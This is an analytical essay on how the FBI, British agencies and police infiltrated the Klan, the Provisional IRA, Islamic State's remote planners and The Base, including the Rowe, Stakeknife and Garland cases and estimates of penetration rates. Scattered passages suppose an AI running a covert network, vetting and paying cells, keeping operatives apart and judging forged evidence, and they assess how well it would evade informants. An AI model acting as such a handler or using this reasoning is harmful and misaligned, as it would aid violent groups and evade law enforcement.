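The Klan had an internal security branch called the Klan Bureau of Investigation. In Birmingham, Alabama, an FBI informant named Gary Thomas Rowe investigated most of the prospective members. According to the Church Committee, Rowe gave their applications to his FBI handler, who copied and returned them. During one meeting, he took the membership list from the files, had it copied and returned it before anyone noticed. An informant in such a post can admit other informants and turn away genuine applicants, so his vetting may leave a group worse off than if it did no vetting.

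The Communist Party had been looking for informers since at least 1949, when several of them testified against its leaders in court. In 1964 the FBI used this suspicion to frame William Albertson, a leading party official in New York who had been a communist since his youth. It forged an informant's report in his handwriting and had it left in a car where other party members would find it. The party had the handwriting examined, concluded that it was his, and expelled him. The Childs brothers, who really were FBI informants, were still among its most trusted members. After the expulsion the FBI tried to recruit Albertson as an actual informant, but he refused. He denied having been an informer until his death in 1972. The forgery became known only when the government released some of its files later in the 1970s. In 1989 the government paid his widow $170,000 to settle her lawsuit.

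Agents did the same to Klan leaders. Drabble describes hundreds of fake letters, some accusing leaders of stealing money and others making them look like informers. Informants also stirred up quarrels at meetings. Several state organisations split into rival factions, and at least one Klansman was killed in the infighting. In 1971 Shelton tried to restore trust by announcing a "second degree" of membership, intended to let Klansmen be sure of one another. By then an informant had been influencing the content of Shelton's speeches.

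Adams told the senators that Klansmen had come to believe that half of their fellow members were informants. If the true share was 6%, they overestimated it about eightfold. A group that acts on such a belief without good evidence badly damages itself. If a Klan of 1,000 expelled half its members at random, it would lose 470 genuine members, and the share of informants would still be 6%.

People who suspect surveillance may also overlook an informant among them. Cook told the Church Committee that the veterans in Buffalo suspected the FBI of opening their mail and tapping their telephones, but never seemed to suspect her. When she finally told them she was an informant, they were almost in shock.

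An AI that kept its operatives apart would avoid some of this damage, because people who have never met can't quarrel. It would still have to judge whether accusations between operatives were true and whether incriminating documents were genuine. The authorities could forge evidence against its most useful operatives, as the FBI did against Albertson, and an AI that knew these people only through text and images might find the forgery harder to detect than the party did.

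### Gary Thomas Rowe and the violence in Alabama

Rowe worked for the FBI inside the Birmingham Klan from about 1959 to 1965. He told the Church Committee that at first he reported no violence, because nobody discussed it at the open meetings. His handler knew violence was taking place and told him to get closer to the men who stayed behind afterwards. They belonged to an "action group" that carried out attacks, and Rowe joined it.

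In May 1961 the Klan attacked the Freedom Riders, black and white activists who were travelling together on buses to challenge segregation. Rowe had warned the FBI about three weeks earlier that the Birmingham police were helping to arrange the attack and had promised the Klansmen 15 minutes without interference. The police did not interfere during those 15 minutes, and the Klansmen beat the riders with chains and clubs. Rowe took part and had his throat cut in the fighting. The police made no arrests. When Rowe asked his FBI contact why nobody had acted, the contact asked whom the bureau could have told, since the police were involved.

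Rowe estimated that he gave warnings of planned violence in the "high dozens". He knew of two attacks that the authorities had prevented as a result, and an agent had told him of a third. These figures rest on his memory, and he could not see everything the FBI did with his reports. But in at least one case, the attack on the Freedom Riders, the FBI had good information in time and the attack still went ahead.

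The FBI formally told Rowe not to take part in violence, but he had to be present to report on it. One of his handlers said "he couldn't be an angel and be a good informant". According to the Church Committee, when Rowe became a squad leader in 1964, headquarters ordered him to give up the position or stop working for the bureau. It told the Birmingham office that informants must not lead or start violence, but this instruction did not forbid them to join in.

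In March 1965 some Klansmen asked Rowe to come with them on an unspecified mission against civil rights marchers. He told his handler, who said to go. That night one of the four men in their car shot and killed Viola Liuzzo, a civil rights worker from Detroit. Rowe reported the murder within hours, and his testimony helped convict the three other men of conspiracy. Two of them later said that Rowe had fired the shot. Alabama indicted him for murder in 1978, but federal courts blocked the prosecution because he had been promised immunity.

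### What the informants prevented, and at what cost

Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in 1965 and 1966, defended the programme before the Church Committee. He said that the FBI could not have solved the murders of three civil rights workers in Mississippi in 1964 without informants high up in the Klan. He also believed that the informants had deterred further murders and bombings, and acknowledged that they had made members deeply mistrust one another. Adams argued that this mistrust had stopped the violence, because Klansmen no longer dared to plan attacks together. He said that the FBI had passed Rowe's unheeded warnings to local police and the Justice Department, and had no authority to make arrests on the spot.

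By the FBI's figures, which Drabble quotes, Klan membership fell from at least 14,000 in 1967 to 4,300 in 1971 and between 1,500 and 1,700 in 1974. But Southern juries also began to convict Klansmen, local police became less tolerant of them, and many white Southerners gradually accepted integration or found other ways to avoid it. The informants probably hastened the decline, but nobody can say by how much. They were most useful where someone was willing to act on their reports, and the Birmingham police were unwilling to do so for years.

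The Church Committee found that the FBI used informants for much more than investigating crimes. Informants reported on lawful politics and private lives, and passed on membership lists and financial records. Cook estimated that she had given the bureau as many as 1,000 names. The FBI had watched the Socialist Workers Party since 1940, although the party had committed no crimes in more than three decades. No court or official outside the bureau had to approve the use of an informant, whereas a wiretap often required a court's approval. Adams conceded that the FBI collected too much and needed guidelines, but he opposed requiring a warrant because an informant could not say in advance what he would hear at a meeting.

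The committee also worried that informants could provoke the crimes they were supposed to report, a danger that entrapment law partly addresses. In one state, the FBI helped an informant set up a rival Klan to draw members away from the original. An FBI official told the senators that the bureau had not sponsored the group and had only paid the informant for information, but the committee's staff found that headquarters had approved the operation. The new Klan gained nearly 200 members, and at one point the two groups faced each other with shotguns. At a rally of several thousand people, a state police official heard the informant call for killing black Americans.

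Drabble reports that some of the Klan's most violent members responded to surveillance in the 1960s by forming small terrorist cells. Over the next two decades, other white supremacists gave up large membership organisations for loose alliances and secret cells, which left the FBI with fewer meetings to attend and fewer membership lists to copy.

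## The Provisional IRA's cells and the agents inside them

The Provisional IRA replaced its large local units with cells about a decade after the FBI's campaign against the Klan, and there is much better evidence than in the Klan's case of how far the cells protected it. The organisation formed in a split in the Irish Republican Army in December 1969. It fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland during the Troubles, the conflict of about 1968 to 1998, and killed some 1,700 people, more than any other group.

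### From battalions to cells

In the early 1970s the IRA was organised like an army. Recruits joined a company in their own neighbourhood, and the companies made up battalions and brigades. A member of a Belfast company usually knew most of the other members, the officers, and some of the houses where the company kept guns. This knowledge became a serious weakness in the mid-1970s, when the police could hold suspects for up to seven days and were getting many of them to confess.

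In December 1977 Irish police arrested the IRA's chief of staff, Seamus Twomey, and found an internal report that blamed these interrogations for breaking its members. The IRA's planners wanted to replace the battalions with cells of about four people, filled as far as possible with recruits whom the police did not know. Each cell would specialise, for example in bombing or sniping. Its members would know one another, but only the leader would deal with the next level up. The cells suited a new strategy, the "Long War", for a campaign expected to last many years. A group that expects to keep losing members needs to limit the damage from each arrest. Brigadier James Glover, who assessed the IRA for the British Army in 1978, thought the cells had made the organisation harder for informers to penetrate.

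The cells still depended on people outside them. Quartermasters issued guns and explosives and took them back, and central departments handled money and bomb-making. The IRA also had an Internal Security Unit, which vetted recruits, reviewed failed operations for security breaches and interrogated suspected informers, according to *Operation Kenova Northern Ireland 'Stakeknife' Legacy Investigation* (Boutcher, 2024). The unit killed those whom an IRA "court martial" found guilty.

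These shared functions could undo the protection the cells gave. Suppose a network has 300 people in 75 cells of four, and one person is a plant, so the penetration rate is one in 300. A plant in an ordinary cell can identify three colleagues, or 1% of the network. A plant in internal security who questions two different members a week will meet about 100 people in a year, a third of the network, and hear what each has been doing.

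Belfast's cells also hid members from one another less well than intended, because members had grown up on the same streets and served prison sentences together. After police arrested a Belfast member named Christopher Black in 1981, he gave evidence against 38 people, far more than a cell contains, although appeal judges later quashed many of the convictions. In rural South Armagh, the IRA kept larger units built around local families. In *The Intelligence War against the IRA*, Leahy (2020) considers South Armagh among the hardest parts of the organisation to infiltrate. Its members had known one another all their lives, which is a better check on a recruit than most that a stranger could devise.

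An AI handler could vet, pay and instruct every cell itself, which would leave no human internal security officer for the police to recruit. Its operatives would not know one another, and workers hired by AI agents see very little of the whole operation. But if several cells shared equipment or premises, somebody would have to hold them. Anyone who obtained the AI's records could also connect all the cells.

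### Stakeknife

In the late 1970s the British Army recruited an agent in the IRA who worked in the Internal Security Unit. His best-known code name was Stakeknife. In 2016 Jon Boutcher, then chief constable of an English police force, began Operation Kenova, an investigation of the case. His interim report came out in 2024, and Operation Kenova's *Final Report* (2025) followed under his successor, Iain Livingstone.

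Newspapers identified Stakeknife in 2003 as Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast man who denied it and died in 2023. The British government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who its agents were. Westminster Brief's *Troubles-era Violence* records a parliamentary exchange of February 2026 in which ministers were still considering whether to make an exception for Stakeknife.

He apparently became an agent because he feared prosecution or wanted money, although his Army file also mentions a wish to end the conflict and discontent with the IRA's leaders. The Army set up a separate office to run him, which the staff called the Rat Hole, and gave him a telephone line staffed day and night. His handlers met him every seven or eight days on average for about a decade. Operation Kenova recovered 3,517 reports containing his information. Some were as trivial as a sighting of two people talking in a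 bar, but many ran to several pages and described the unit's investigations from the inside.

His position gave him a reason to ask about other people's work. When an operation failed, the unit had to find out who had known about it, so he could learn about cells he had never belonged to. He was also well placed to hear which members were under suspicion. An IRA member who reported a suspected informer might unknowingly be reporting to the British Army, much as Klansmen in Birmingham handed their membership applications to Gary Thomas Rowe.

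An Army document called him one of the most productive long-term agents in Northern Ireland, but early in the operation MI5 noted that the police had described him as "an unreliable, mercenary petty criminal". MI5 added that he had often failed to warn of IRA activities, and that a very large proportion of the plans he reported seemed to come to nothing. Boutcher thinks people found the idea of a spy among the spy-hunters so satisfying that they believed legends about the case and managed him badly.

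### What his handlers knew

Operation Kenova's investigators sent prosecutors files that implicated Stakeknife in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people, according to the summary published with its *Final Report*. He often told his handlers about his part in these crimes. In one case he gave them the date, time and place of an abduction beforehand, but they passed this on to the police only after the victim was dead.

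From 1982 the Army's agent handlers belonged to the Force Research Unit. They were supposed to share intelligence with Special Branch, the intelligence department of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force. Special Branch did not always act on what it received. In one case it knew when and where the IRA would seize a man, decided he would come to no harm, and did not warn him. Security forces were watching the first house the IRA took him to, but their superiors called them off. After his murder, detectives identified the house and planned to search it, but senior Special Branch officers stopped them.

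The Army marked many of Stakeknife's reports so that no one could act on them without its agreement, and Special Branch officers told Operation Kenova that these markings had stopped them from acting. Army officers replied that the RUC was responsible for using the intelligence. As a result, information that could have saved lives was filed and not used. The police did use Stakeknife's information to rescue at least one captive.

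Operation Kenova also found evidence that the handlers protected him from the police. When he was wanted for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment, they continued to meet him, coached him for police interviews and helped to invent a defence. They twice flew him on holiday in a military aircraft while the police were looking for him. MI5 knew about his work in the Internal Security Unit from the outset and received his intelligence throughout, although it had previously said its involvement was much more limited.

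Prosecutors brought no charges in any of the 29 files. Scappaticci and some other suspects had died, and the Ministry of Defence said that most of the Army's original records no longer existed. The surviving reports were often copies of summaries, which were hard to use in court. Prosecutors also pointed out that Special Branch and MI5 had known the Army was running an agent in the unit, which weakened the case against individual handlers.

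Handlers got little help from the rules of the time. Under Army directives, the main purpose of running agents was to penetrate terrorist groups, but nobody could authorise an illegal act. Belonging to the IRA was a crime, so an agent inside it broke the law just by being a member. Police and intelligence officers repeatedly asked for legislation, but ministers considered it politically unachievable. Parliament has since created rules and outside oversight for the use of agents.

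Other agents besides Stakeknife took part in violence. Some people who survived IRA torture named their attackers to Boutcher's team, which established that several of those attackers had been agents at the time. The agents' handlers did not record these crimes in the notes that survive. The Force Research Unit also ran Brian Nelson, who became head of intelligence for a loyalist paramilitary group opposed to the IRA. His role was another shared function, because he collected information about targets for gunmen in different units. Desmond de Silva, a lawyer who reviewed the case for the government in 2012, concluded that the Army and Special Branch had advance notice of a series of assassinations and did nothing to prevent them.

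### Lives saved and lost

Former members of the Force Research Unit said Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher puts the number of identifiable people saved between the high single figures and the low double figures. He thinks the operation probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

The unit reached its much larger figures by estimating how many people a captured weapon or bomb might have killed, and crediting that number to the agent who had revealed it. But the IRA might never have used the weapon, and the police might have found it without the agent. Boutcher's estimate may miss some rescues, because his team saw about 90% of the written reports attributed to Stakeknife and some warnings may have left no record. Still, the total would reach the hundreds only if a very large number of rescues were missing from the reports his team saw.

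Boutcher also explains why one agent can seldom save so many people. Every time the authorities act on his information, they give the organisation a clue that could expose him. If each intervention carried a 10% chance of exposing him, he would have about an even chance of remaining undetected after six or seven, and only a 12% chance after 20. Handlers who want to keep an agent for a decade must therefore ignore most of what he tells them about planned attacks, or find a way to disguise the source. The authorities face the same problem later, when they choose between watching a network and making arrests.

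An agent's success may also endanger other people. After an operation failed, the IRA looked for the informer responsible and might well blame the wrong person. Boutcher found that some of the people the Internal Security Unit killed had never worked for the security forces. Members sometimes made accusations to win a dispute within the IRA or to get rid of a lover's husband or wife. The unit obtained confessions through torture and false promises of release, so a confession was weak evidence that someone had informed. The IRA's leaders may have tolerated these mistakes because the killings frightened other people out of informing.

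### Denis Donaldson and the dispute over the ceasefires

British agents also reached the political side of the movement. Denis Donaldson, a former republican prisoner, was an administrator for Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA. Leahy recounts that Donaldson admitted in December 2005 that he had been informing since the 1980s. A gunman killed him at a cottage in Donegal four months later. In his job, Donaldson would have learned more about the party's discussions and personalities than about planned bombings, and this political information mattered more to the British government once it was negotiating. By the 1990s, Stakeknife's handlers wanted similar information and asked Stakeknife for his opinion of developments among the republican leaders.

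The two exposures convinced many people that spies had beaten the IRA. *Nobody Won*, Urwin's favourable review of Leahy's book, describes this as the increasingly dominant account of how the campaign ended. Leahy disagrees. He accepts that agents did damage, especially in Belfast, but argues that the leadership and many rural units remained hard to penetrate and that the IRA could have gone on fighting. In his view, political considerations did more than agents to produce the ceasefires of the 1990s. Sinn Féin could win votes but could not win over most nationalists while the violence continued, and the British government was willing to talk.

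Aaron Edwards takes the opposite view in *Agents of Influence*, a 2021 book on British intelligence, arguing that sustained intelligence pressure defeated republican terrorism. Gartin (2021), who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, finds the argument persuasive. Edwards credits electronic surveillance, covert action and the courts as well as informers, so even if he is right about the outcome, it is difficult to say how much the informers contributed.

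The republican newspaper An Phoblacht quotes an argument that Danny Morrison, Sinn Féin's former publicity director, makes in Leahy's book. Morrison asks whether the British would have let the IRA bomb the prime minister's hotel in Brighton in 1984, or fire mortars at Downing Street in 1991, to protect an informer. Leahy points to the large shipments of Libyan weapons that reached Ireland in the mid-1980s, and quotes Morrison's claim that the IRA was heavily armed when it called its ceasefire. Morrison has an obvious interest in showing that the IRA stopped from a position of strength, but the attacks are still evidence that agents did not know everything. They are weaker evidence about how many agents there were, because cells were meant to keep an agent in Belfast from learning about a bomb in Brighton. France also intercepted another Libyan shipment in 1987, so not all of the weapons got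 through.

The timing of the decline in violence also makes it harder to credit the best-known agents with it. By the CAIN archive's count, total deaths in the conflict fell from nearly 300 in 1976 to about 110 in 1977, then mostly stayed between 60 and 120 a year until the ceasefires. The largest fall in that period came before the new cells were fully in place, and around the time the Army was first cultivating Stakeknife. Agents may have helped keep deaths down afterwards, but nobody can observe how many people the IRA would have killed without them.

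Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Intelligence could have contained the campaign by preventing many attacks, yet left the IRA able to continue. The evidence fits this reading better than a military collapse. Hopkins (2021), in *Book Review*, notes that scholars still disagree about the basic character of the conflict, which affects how they explain the ceasefires.

### How many members were informers

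The most widely repeated estimate is that one in four IRA members was an agent, rising to one in two among senior members. It comes from Ian Hurst, a former soldier in the Force Research Unit, who gave it in connection with an Irish inquiry into the murder of two police officers. Hurst had inside knowledge of Army agents, but he had no IRA membership list from which to calculate a proportion, and a junior soldier would not have known the identities of most agents whom Special Branch or MI5 ran. Boutcher's investigators also found several false claims in a book about Stakeknife that Hurst co-wrote under the name Martin Ingram, including murders wrongly attributed to the agent.

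If a quarter of the members had been agents, 68% of four-person cells would have contained at least one. At the higher rate, a seven-member leadership council would almost certainly have contained one too. The IRA's many successful attacks cast doubt on such figures but don't rule them out, because handlers sometimes let operations go ahead.

It is also unclear whom the estimates include. A common figure for the late 1980s is about 300 people in active units and another 450 in supporting roles. One quarter would be 75 agents if only the active units are counted and nearly 190 if the supporting roles are included. Many useful informers were neighbours, relatives or petty criminals who heard things but did not belong to the IRA. Counting them as agents but not as members would inflate the share, as probably happened with the FBI's informants in the Klan.

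Neither of Hurst's proportions has a sound basis, and no better figure has replaced them. History Ireland's *The Intelligence War Against the IRA*, a more critical review of Leahy's book, concludes that the full extent of the infiltration will probably never be known. The number of people the IRA killed as informers isn't a reliable measure of it either, because some of them were innocent and real agents such as Stakeknife survived.

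## Islamic State planners and the undercover officers among their recruits

From about 2014, Islamic State members working mostly from Syria and Iraq looked for attackers in Europe and North America. These members, whom analysts call virtual planners, directed recruits by online message and rarely met them. Unlike the IRA in South Armagh, they could not ask people who had known a recruit since childhood. They learned nearly everything they knew about a recruit online, so their position was much like an AI recruiter's.

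### How the planners found and directed attackers

Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, left for Syria in 2013 while on bail. He became the most prominent of about a dozen English speakers in Raqqa whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017), published in *CTC Sentinel*, reconstructed the group's methods from court filings and interviews. The planners contacted people who praised Islamic State on Twitter, or let such people find them. Emanuel Lutchman, of Rochester, New York, got contact details for the planner Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani from an Islamic State document online. Strangers have to find each other in the open before they can move to an encrypted app, so the police had a chance to notice the first contact.

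Many of these sympathisers wanted to move to Islamic State territory, but as travel became harder, planners urged them to attack at home instead. The planners suggested targets, gave religious approval, kept up the recruits' resolve, and asked for videos that would let Islamic State claim the attack. Al-Sudani also arranged for one recruit, Mohamed Jalloh, to receive $700. Different planners gave such similar instructions that Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens thought they might be sharing a script. But Meleagrou-Hitchens told a news agency, in an interview published by Rappler as *Many lone wolf attacks coached from afar*, that Islamic State's leaders seemed to leave the planners largely to themselves. If so, probably nobody else was checking their recruits.

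Rachid Kassim did similar work in France through a Telegram channel. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens cite an estimate that he was behind more than half of the 17 plots that the French authorities stopped in 2016. *The Fires Next Time*, an article in Small Wars Journal, reports that he also formed cells remotely, one of which tried to set off a bomb near Notre-Dame cathedral. But two teenagers he had encouraged did murder an elderly priest in Normandy in July 2016.

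Choosing the wrong recruit did much less harm to a planner than it would have done to the al-Qaida branch in Saudi Arabia, which turned online volunteers away. When Hussain and another Legion member asked a Minnesota man, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, to carry out an attack, he refused. American prosecutors later convicted Ali-Skelton of lying about the contact, but they could not reach the men in Raqqa. Military strikes, however, killed Hussain and three other influential planners in 2015 and 2016, and Kassim in February 2017.

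### Eight American plots

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens studied 38 plots and attacks in the United States that Islamic State had inspired between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight, or 21%, involved contact with a planner. Planners were also involved in six other terrorism cases, some of them about travel to join the group, which brings the total to 14 cases and 19 people in the United States. Planners may have been more active in Europe, where another study found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots between 2014 and October 2016.

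The two researchers did not count how many of the eight American plots were infiltrated, but case records show that an FBI informant or undercover officer was in touch with the plotters in at least five. All three of Lutchman's accomplices worked for the FBI. In North Carolina, Justin Sullivan's father reported him to the police, and an undercover officer then won Sullivan's confidence online. In Ohio, an informant communicated with both Munir Abdulkader and Hussain about an attack in which the informant would take part. Al-Sudani himself put Jalloh in touch with a supporter in the United States, hoping the two would plan an attack together, but the supporter was an FBI informant.

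The fifth case is the attack at Garland, Texas. In a sixth, a confidential source who had talked to one of the plotters tipped off the FBI. Five out of eight is 63%, but with so few cases, one more or one fewer would change the share by more than 12 percentage points.

Contact with a well-known planner could expose an otherwise careful recruit even when no undercover officer was involved. Usaamah Rahim of Boston came under surveillance partly because he was in contact with Hussain, who was helping him plan a murder. Police and FBI officers shot Rahim dead in June 2015 when he came at them with a knife.

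### The undercover officer at Garland

On 3 May 2015, Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside a Prophet Muhammad cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, while an undercover FBI officer was yards away. They wounded a security guard, Bruce Joiner, before police killed them both.

Joiner sued the government, and the federal appeals court's opinion in *Joiner v. United States* (2020, published by FindLaw) describes how the officer came to be there. He was a dangle who approached Erick Hendricks, a South Carolina man trying to set up an Islamic State cell, and posed as a Muslim who wanted to join the group. Hendricks vetted him and then asked him to help find recruits. On Hendricks's instructions, the officer contacted Simpson on 23 April. The next day he wrote "Tear up Texas", and Simpson replied that there was no need to be direct. Hendricks was on the no-fly list, so the officer volunteered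 to go to Texas. He drove to the site with the attackers' car behind his, sent Hendricks reports on the way, and photographed the entrance just before the shooting began.

Hendricks had been on his guard against infiltrators. In its ruling on his own appeal, *United States v. Erick Hendricks* (2020), the Sixth Circuit noted the government's evidence that he had shared documents on how to identify undercover officers. He had also reminded an associate that the punishment for informing on a Muslim was death. He still accepted the officer, and four other people he had approached later testified against him. After the attack, he wrote a statement claiming to have 71 trained soldiers in 15 states.

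The officer did not prevent the attack, and testified that it had surprised him, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Undercover FBI Agent Surprised When Terror Attack Began in Garland, Texas*. He had been in contact with Simpson for only ten days, and Simpson also had conversations the officer could not overhear. The FBI's director said that one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas on the day of the attack. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that the terrorist was believed to be Hussain, and that the FBI could not read the messages. So the officer could see what Hendricks was planning, but may not have had access to the most important conversation.

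Joiner argued that the officer had contributed to the violence. The judges held that the officer's conduct did not amount to taking part in it, and dismissed the case before trial because the law protects the government from suits over this kind of discretionary decision. They did not decide whether the FBI should have seen the attack coming.

### The New York plot of 2016

In April 2016 Abdulrahman El Bahnasawy, a Canadian teenager, messaged another undercover FBI officer, who was posing as a jihadist on social media. According to Stratfor, El Bahnasawy said he wanted to attack New York and asked for help planning it. Over the next few weeks he gave the officer access to nearly the whole plot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces The Court's Unsealing Of Charges*, a 2017 press release based on court filings, describes how he introduced the officer to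 two other men. Talha Haroon, an American in Pakistan, allegedly planned to join the attack, and Russell Salic, in the Philippines, allegedly helped pay for it. El Bahnasawy shipped his bomb-making materials to the officer and gave Salic the officer's account details, and about $423 arrived in the account.

The FBI arrested El Bahnasawy on 21 May, the night he reached New Jersey. He pleaded guilty that October, and in December 2018 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, as the department announced in *Abdulrahman El Bahnasawy Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. His plea makes the account of his own actions fairly reliable, but the accusations against Haroon and Salic were still untested when he was sentenced. El Bahnasawy's lawyers said he was mentally ill and the officer had encouraged him. Prosecutors replied that the plot was well under way before he met the officer, according to iNFOnews.

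El Bahnasawy, not a planner abroad, let the officer into the group. He told the officer that he was also seeking approval from Islamic State's branch in Pakistan. If the branch had given it, it would have been backing a four-man group in which three members already trusted an undercover officer.

### The Sun's investigator and Naa'imur Rahman

Hussain may himself have recruited an impostor in June 2015. The Sun, a British newspaper, reported that he had recruited its undercover investigator to bomb an Armed Forces Day parade in south London and had taught him to build the device. A police statement in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2015) confirms only that The Sun shared information that could indicate terrorist or criminal activity. The Metropolitan Police did not comment directly on the newspaper's report, according to ITV News' *Islamic State 'targeted Armed Forces Day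 event in UK'* (2015). The reported plot never led to a trial, so the messages were not tested in court. Hussain probably did correspond with the investigator, but The Sun's report is the only evidence of how close this came to a real attack.

The investigator worked for a newspaper and became a plant only when his employer went to the police. In the same year, Hussain was exchanging messages with Junead Khan, a delivery driver who was scouting American air bases in England for soldiers to kill. Khan was sincere, and a court later jailed him for life, as Forces News reported in *Extremist Given Life For Terror Attack Plot On Forces In UK*. Hussain would have had trouble telling the two men apart, because both would have appeared to him as willing young Britons who answered his messages.

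Naa'imur Rahman was a genuine recruit whose supposed Islamic State handlers were undercover officers. PoliticsHome's *Man behind Downing Street bomb plot jailed for life* reports that Rahman, a 20-year-old Londoner, contacted an FBI officer posing as an Islamic State handler. From then on he was dealing with a network of role-players from the FBI, MI5 and the Metropolitan Police, according to a police statement quoted in Euronews's *ISIS supporter who plotted to kill British PM Teresa May* (2018). In September 2017 he asked one of them on Telegram to put him in a sleeper cell "ASAP". In November he collected a bag from undercover officers, and police arrested him as he walked through London with a fake bomb and a fake suicide vest, supplied by the security services, that he thought were real. Dearden (2018) reported in The Independent that the judge found Rahman had planned a major attack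 and set a minimum term of 30 years.

Rahman could have asked his handler for proof, but he had no independent way of reaching Islamic State to check it. Undercover officers have since got close to British plotters who were doing their own recruiting. One officer built a relationship with Walid Saadaoui, the leader of one such plot, and the Crown Prosecution Service credits that officer with making sure the plot failed.

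### How many prosecutions involved a plant

Two American universities tracked Islamic State cases from March 2014, when the first charges appeared. The Center on National Security at Fordham's law school published its first count in June 2015 and a larger one in *Case by Case* (2016). Courthouse News reported the first count. In December 2015 the Program on Extremism at George Washington University, where Hughes was deputy director, published a count of people charged. Each case in the table is one person.

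| Count | Cases | Share with an informant or undercover officer |
|---|---|---|
| Fordham, to June 2015 | 59 | 49% (29 cases) |
| George Washington, to late 2015 | 71 | 55% |
| Fordham, to June 2016 | 101 | 59% |
| Fordham, domestic plots only, to June 2016 | 42 | 71% |

The share of cases involving an informant or undercover officer was rising. In 2016 the New York Times put it at about 67%, according to Business Insider's *The FBI 'is manufacturing terrorism cases' on a greater scale*. By August 2017 there were 135 defendants, and Fordham University said that prosecutions relied increasingly on informants and undercover officers. If Fordham's researchers counted the same way both times, about 31 of the 42 cases they added in the second year involved an informant or undercover officer, or 74%. They may also have learned about informants in some older cases, which would make the rise look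 steeper than it was.

Counting only stings gives a lower figure, because an informant can help to convict somebody without supplying a fake bomb or taking part in the plot. The Intercept's *FBI Stings Zero In on ISIS Sympathizers. Few Have Terrorist Links* (2017) counted 63 people whom the FBI had arrested in stings by April of that year, equal to 47% of the defendants in Fordham's August total.

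These shares are not penetration rates. Three of the four members of Lutchman's group were plants and El Bahnasawy's group had one, but the tables would count both as cases with a plant. More than half of Fordham's cases were also unrelated to attacks in the United States, and most of those concerned people trying to join Islamic State abroad.

Prosecutions also overstate how many plots had a plant in them, because a plant makes a prosecution more likely. He brings the plot to the FBI's attention and then supplies the evidence. Suppose that a plot with a plant is k times as likely to become a known case as a plot without one. If 71% of known cases have a plant, the true share among all plots is

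0.71 / (0.71 + 0.29k)

That comes to 45% if k is 3, and 20% if k is 10. Nobody knows the value of k, because nobody can count the plots the authorities never discovered.

The FBI had far more investigations than court cases. Its director said in 2016 that more than 900 were open, and CNN (2018) put the number at about 1,000 at the end of 2017, when new charges were becoming rare. Many of these investigations may have found no crime, but their number shows how little of the FBI's work became public. Some plots may also have existed only because of the FBI. Michael German, a former undercover officer, accuses the bureau of manufacturing cases. Any such cases raise the share of prosecutions that involved a plant, but they are not evidence of how well genuine plotters screened their recruits.

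Fordham's count is also biased in the other direction, because it could include only the informants Fordham knew about, and prosecutors do not always disclose them. Its researchers reduced the selection problem a little by including seven people who died before being charged. Among them were Hussain, the married couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015, and the lone gunman who killed 49 in Orlando in June 2016. The couple and the gunman didn't need to recruit strangers, so the FBI had no opening to plant a false accomplice.

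### What a planner could check

A planner could read a recruit's old posts, ask other sympathisers about him, give him a small task, or ask him to pledge allegiance. These checks do little to stop a police force, which can keep up a false account for months. Al-Sudani set a harder test, of the kind Hegghammer recommends. He told Lutchman that Islamic State would accept him in Libya only after he carried out an attack in the United States. No undercover officer could have passed that test, but it could show that Lutchman was genuine only once the plot was over, so it could not protect the plot from informants.

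Recommendations from people the plotters had reason to trust exposed them further to infiltration. Hendricks sent an undercover officer to Simpson, El Bahnasawy introduced one to Haroon and Salic, and al-Sudani recommended an informant to Jalloh.

Distance also hid the recruits' weaknesses. Lutchman had a long history of mental illness, was unemployed, and begged outside the restaurant he planned to attack. The FBI's informants had to give him the $40 he needed for supplies. Al-Sudani could have learned this from a short visit to Rochester, but he was in Syria, while the FBI could put three people in the same room as Lutchman. An AI could search public records much faster than al-Sudani and might have found Lutchman's criminal convictions, but it would still have needed somebody local to tell it about the three accomplices.

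The planners and their recruits were also in a hurry. Lutchman first wrote to al-Sudani in December 2015 and was supposed to attack on New Year's Eve. El Bahnasawy was arrested less than two months after he first messaged the undercover officer. Waiting longer might have exposed some of the plants, but a recruit could also lose his nerve or attract the police with his posts. A planner who risked little by trusting the wrong person had good reason not to wait.

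Infiltration worked better when the recruits did not know one another. Suppose five of a planner's ten recruits are plants. If all ten work alone, none of the five genuine recruits has a plant beside them. If the planner pairs them at random, as al-Sudani tried to pair Jalloh with a partner, each genuine recruit has a four in nine chance of getting a genuine partner, so on average about two of the five would work without a plant.

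## The Base, the Whitmer kidnapping plot and the law of entrapment

Islamic State's planners did little screening, partly because a bad recruit could not hurt them in Syria. The Base, an American neo-Nazi network, also recruited online, but it interviewed applicants before admitting them. Rinaldo Nazzaro founded it in July 2018 to prepare for a race war and bring down the US government, according to *Examining Extremism*, a profile by the American think tank CSIS. He moved to Saint Petersburg that year and took Russian citizenship, which put him beyond the reach of American police. By July 2019 The Base had about 50 members, one of whom was an undercover FBI agent.

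### How The Base vetted an FBI agent and a reporter

Applicants exchanged emails with the group, filled in a written application and spoke to members on a call. According to *The Base Tapes*, an investigation by Australia's ABC, the group asked everyone the same questions about ethnicity, fitness, political beliefs and useful skills. This was more than most Islamic State planners asked, but nearly all of it relied on the applicant's word rather than the hard-to-fake signs that Hegghammer recommends.

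At least three outsiders got through The Base's vetting in 2019. The Informant's *Cracking open The Base* reports that a Canadian journalist, Ryan Thorpe, was briefly a member and used what he learned to identify a soldier who was recruiting for the group in Winnipeg. An anti-fascist activist stayed much longer. The third was the FBI agent, Scott Payne. Payne and Shephard's *How I Went Undercover to Expose America's Nazis* (2025) describes how he contacted the group in July, took part in an online vetting interview, met members in Georgia, and belonged to their cell by August. Somebody also recorded the vetting calls, and the SPLC, an American civil rights organisation, obtained 83 hours of them, which gave outsiders an archive of genuine applicants talking about themselves.

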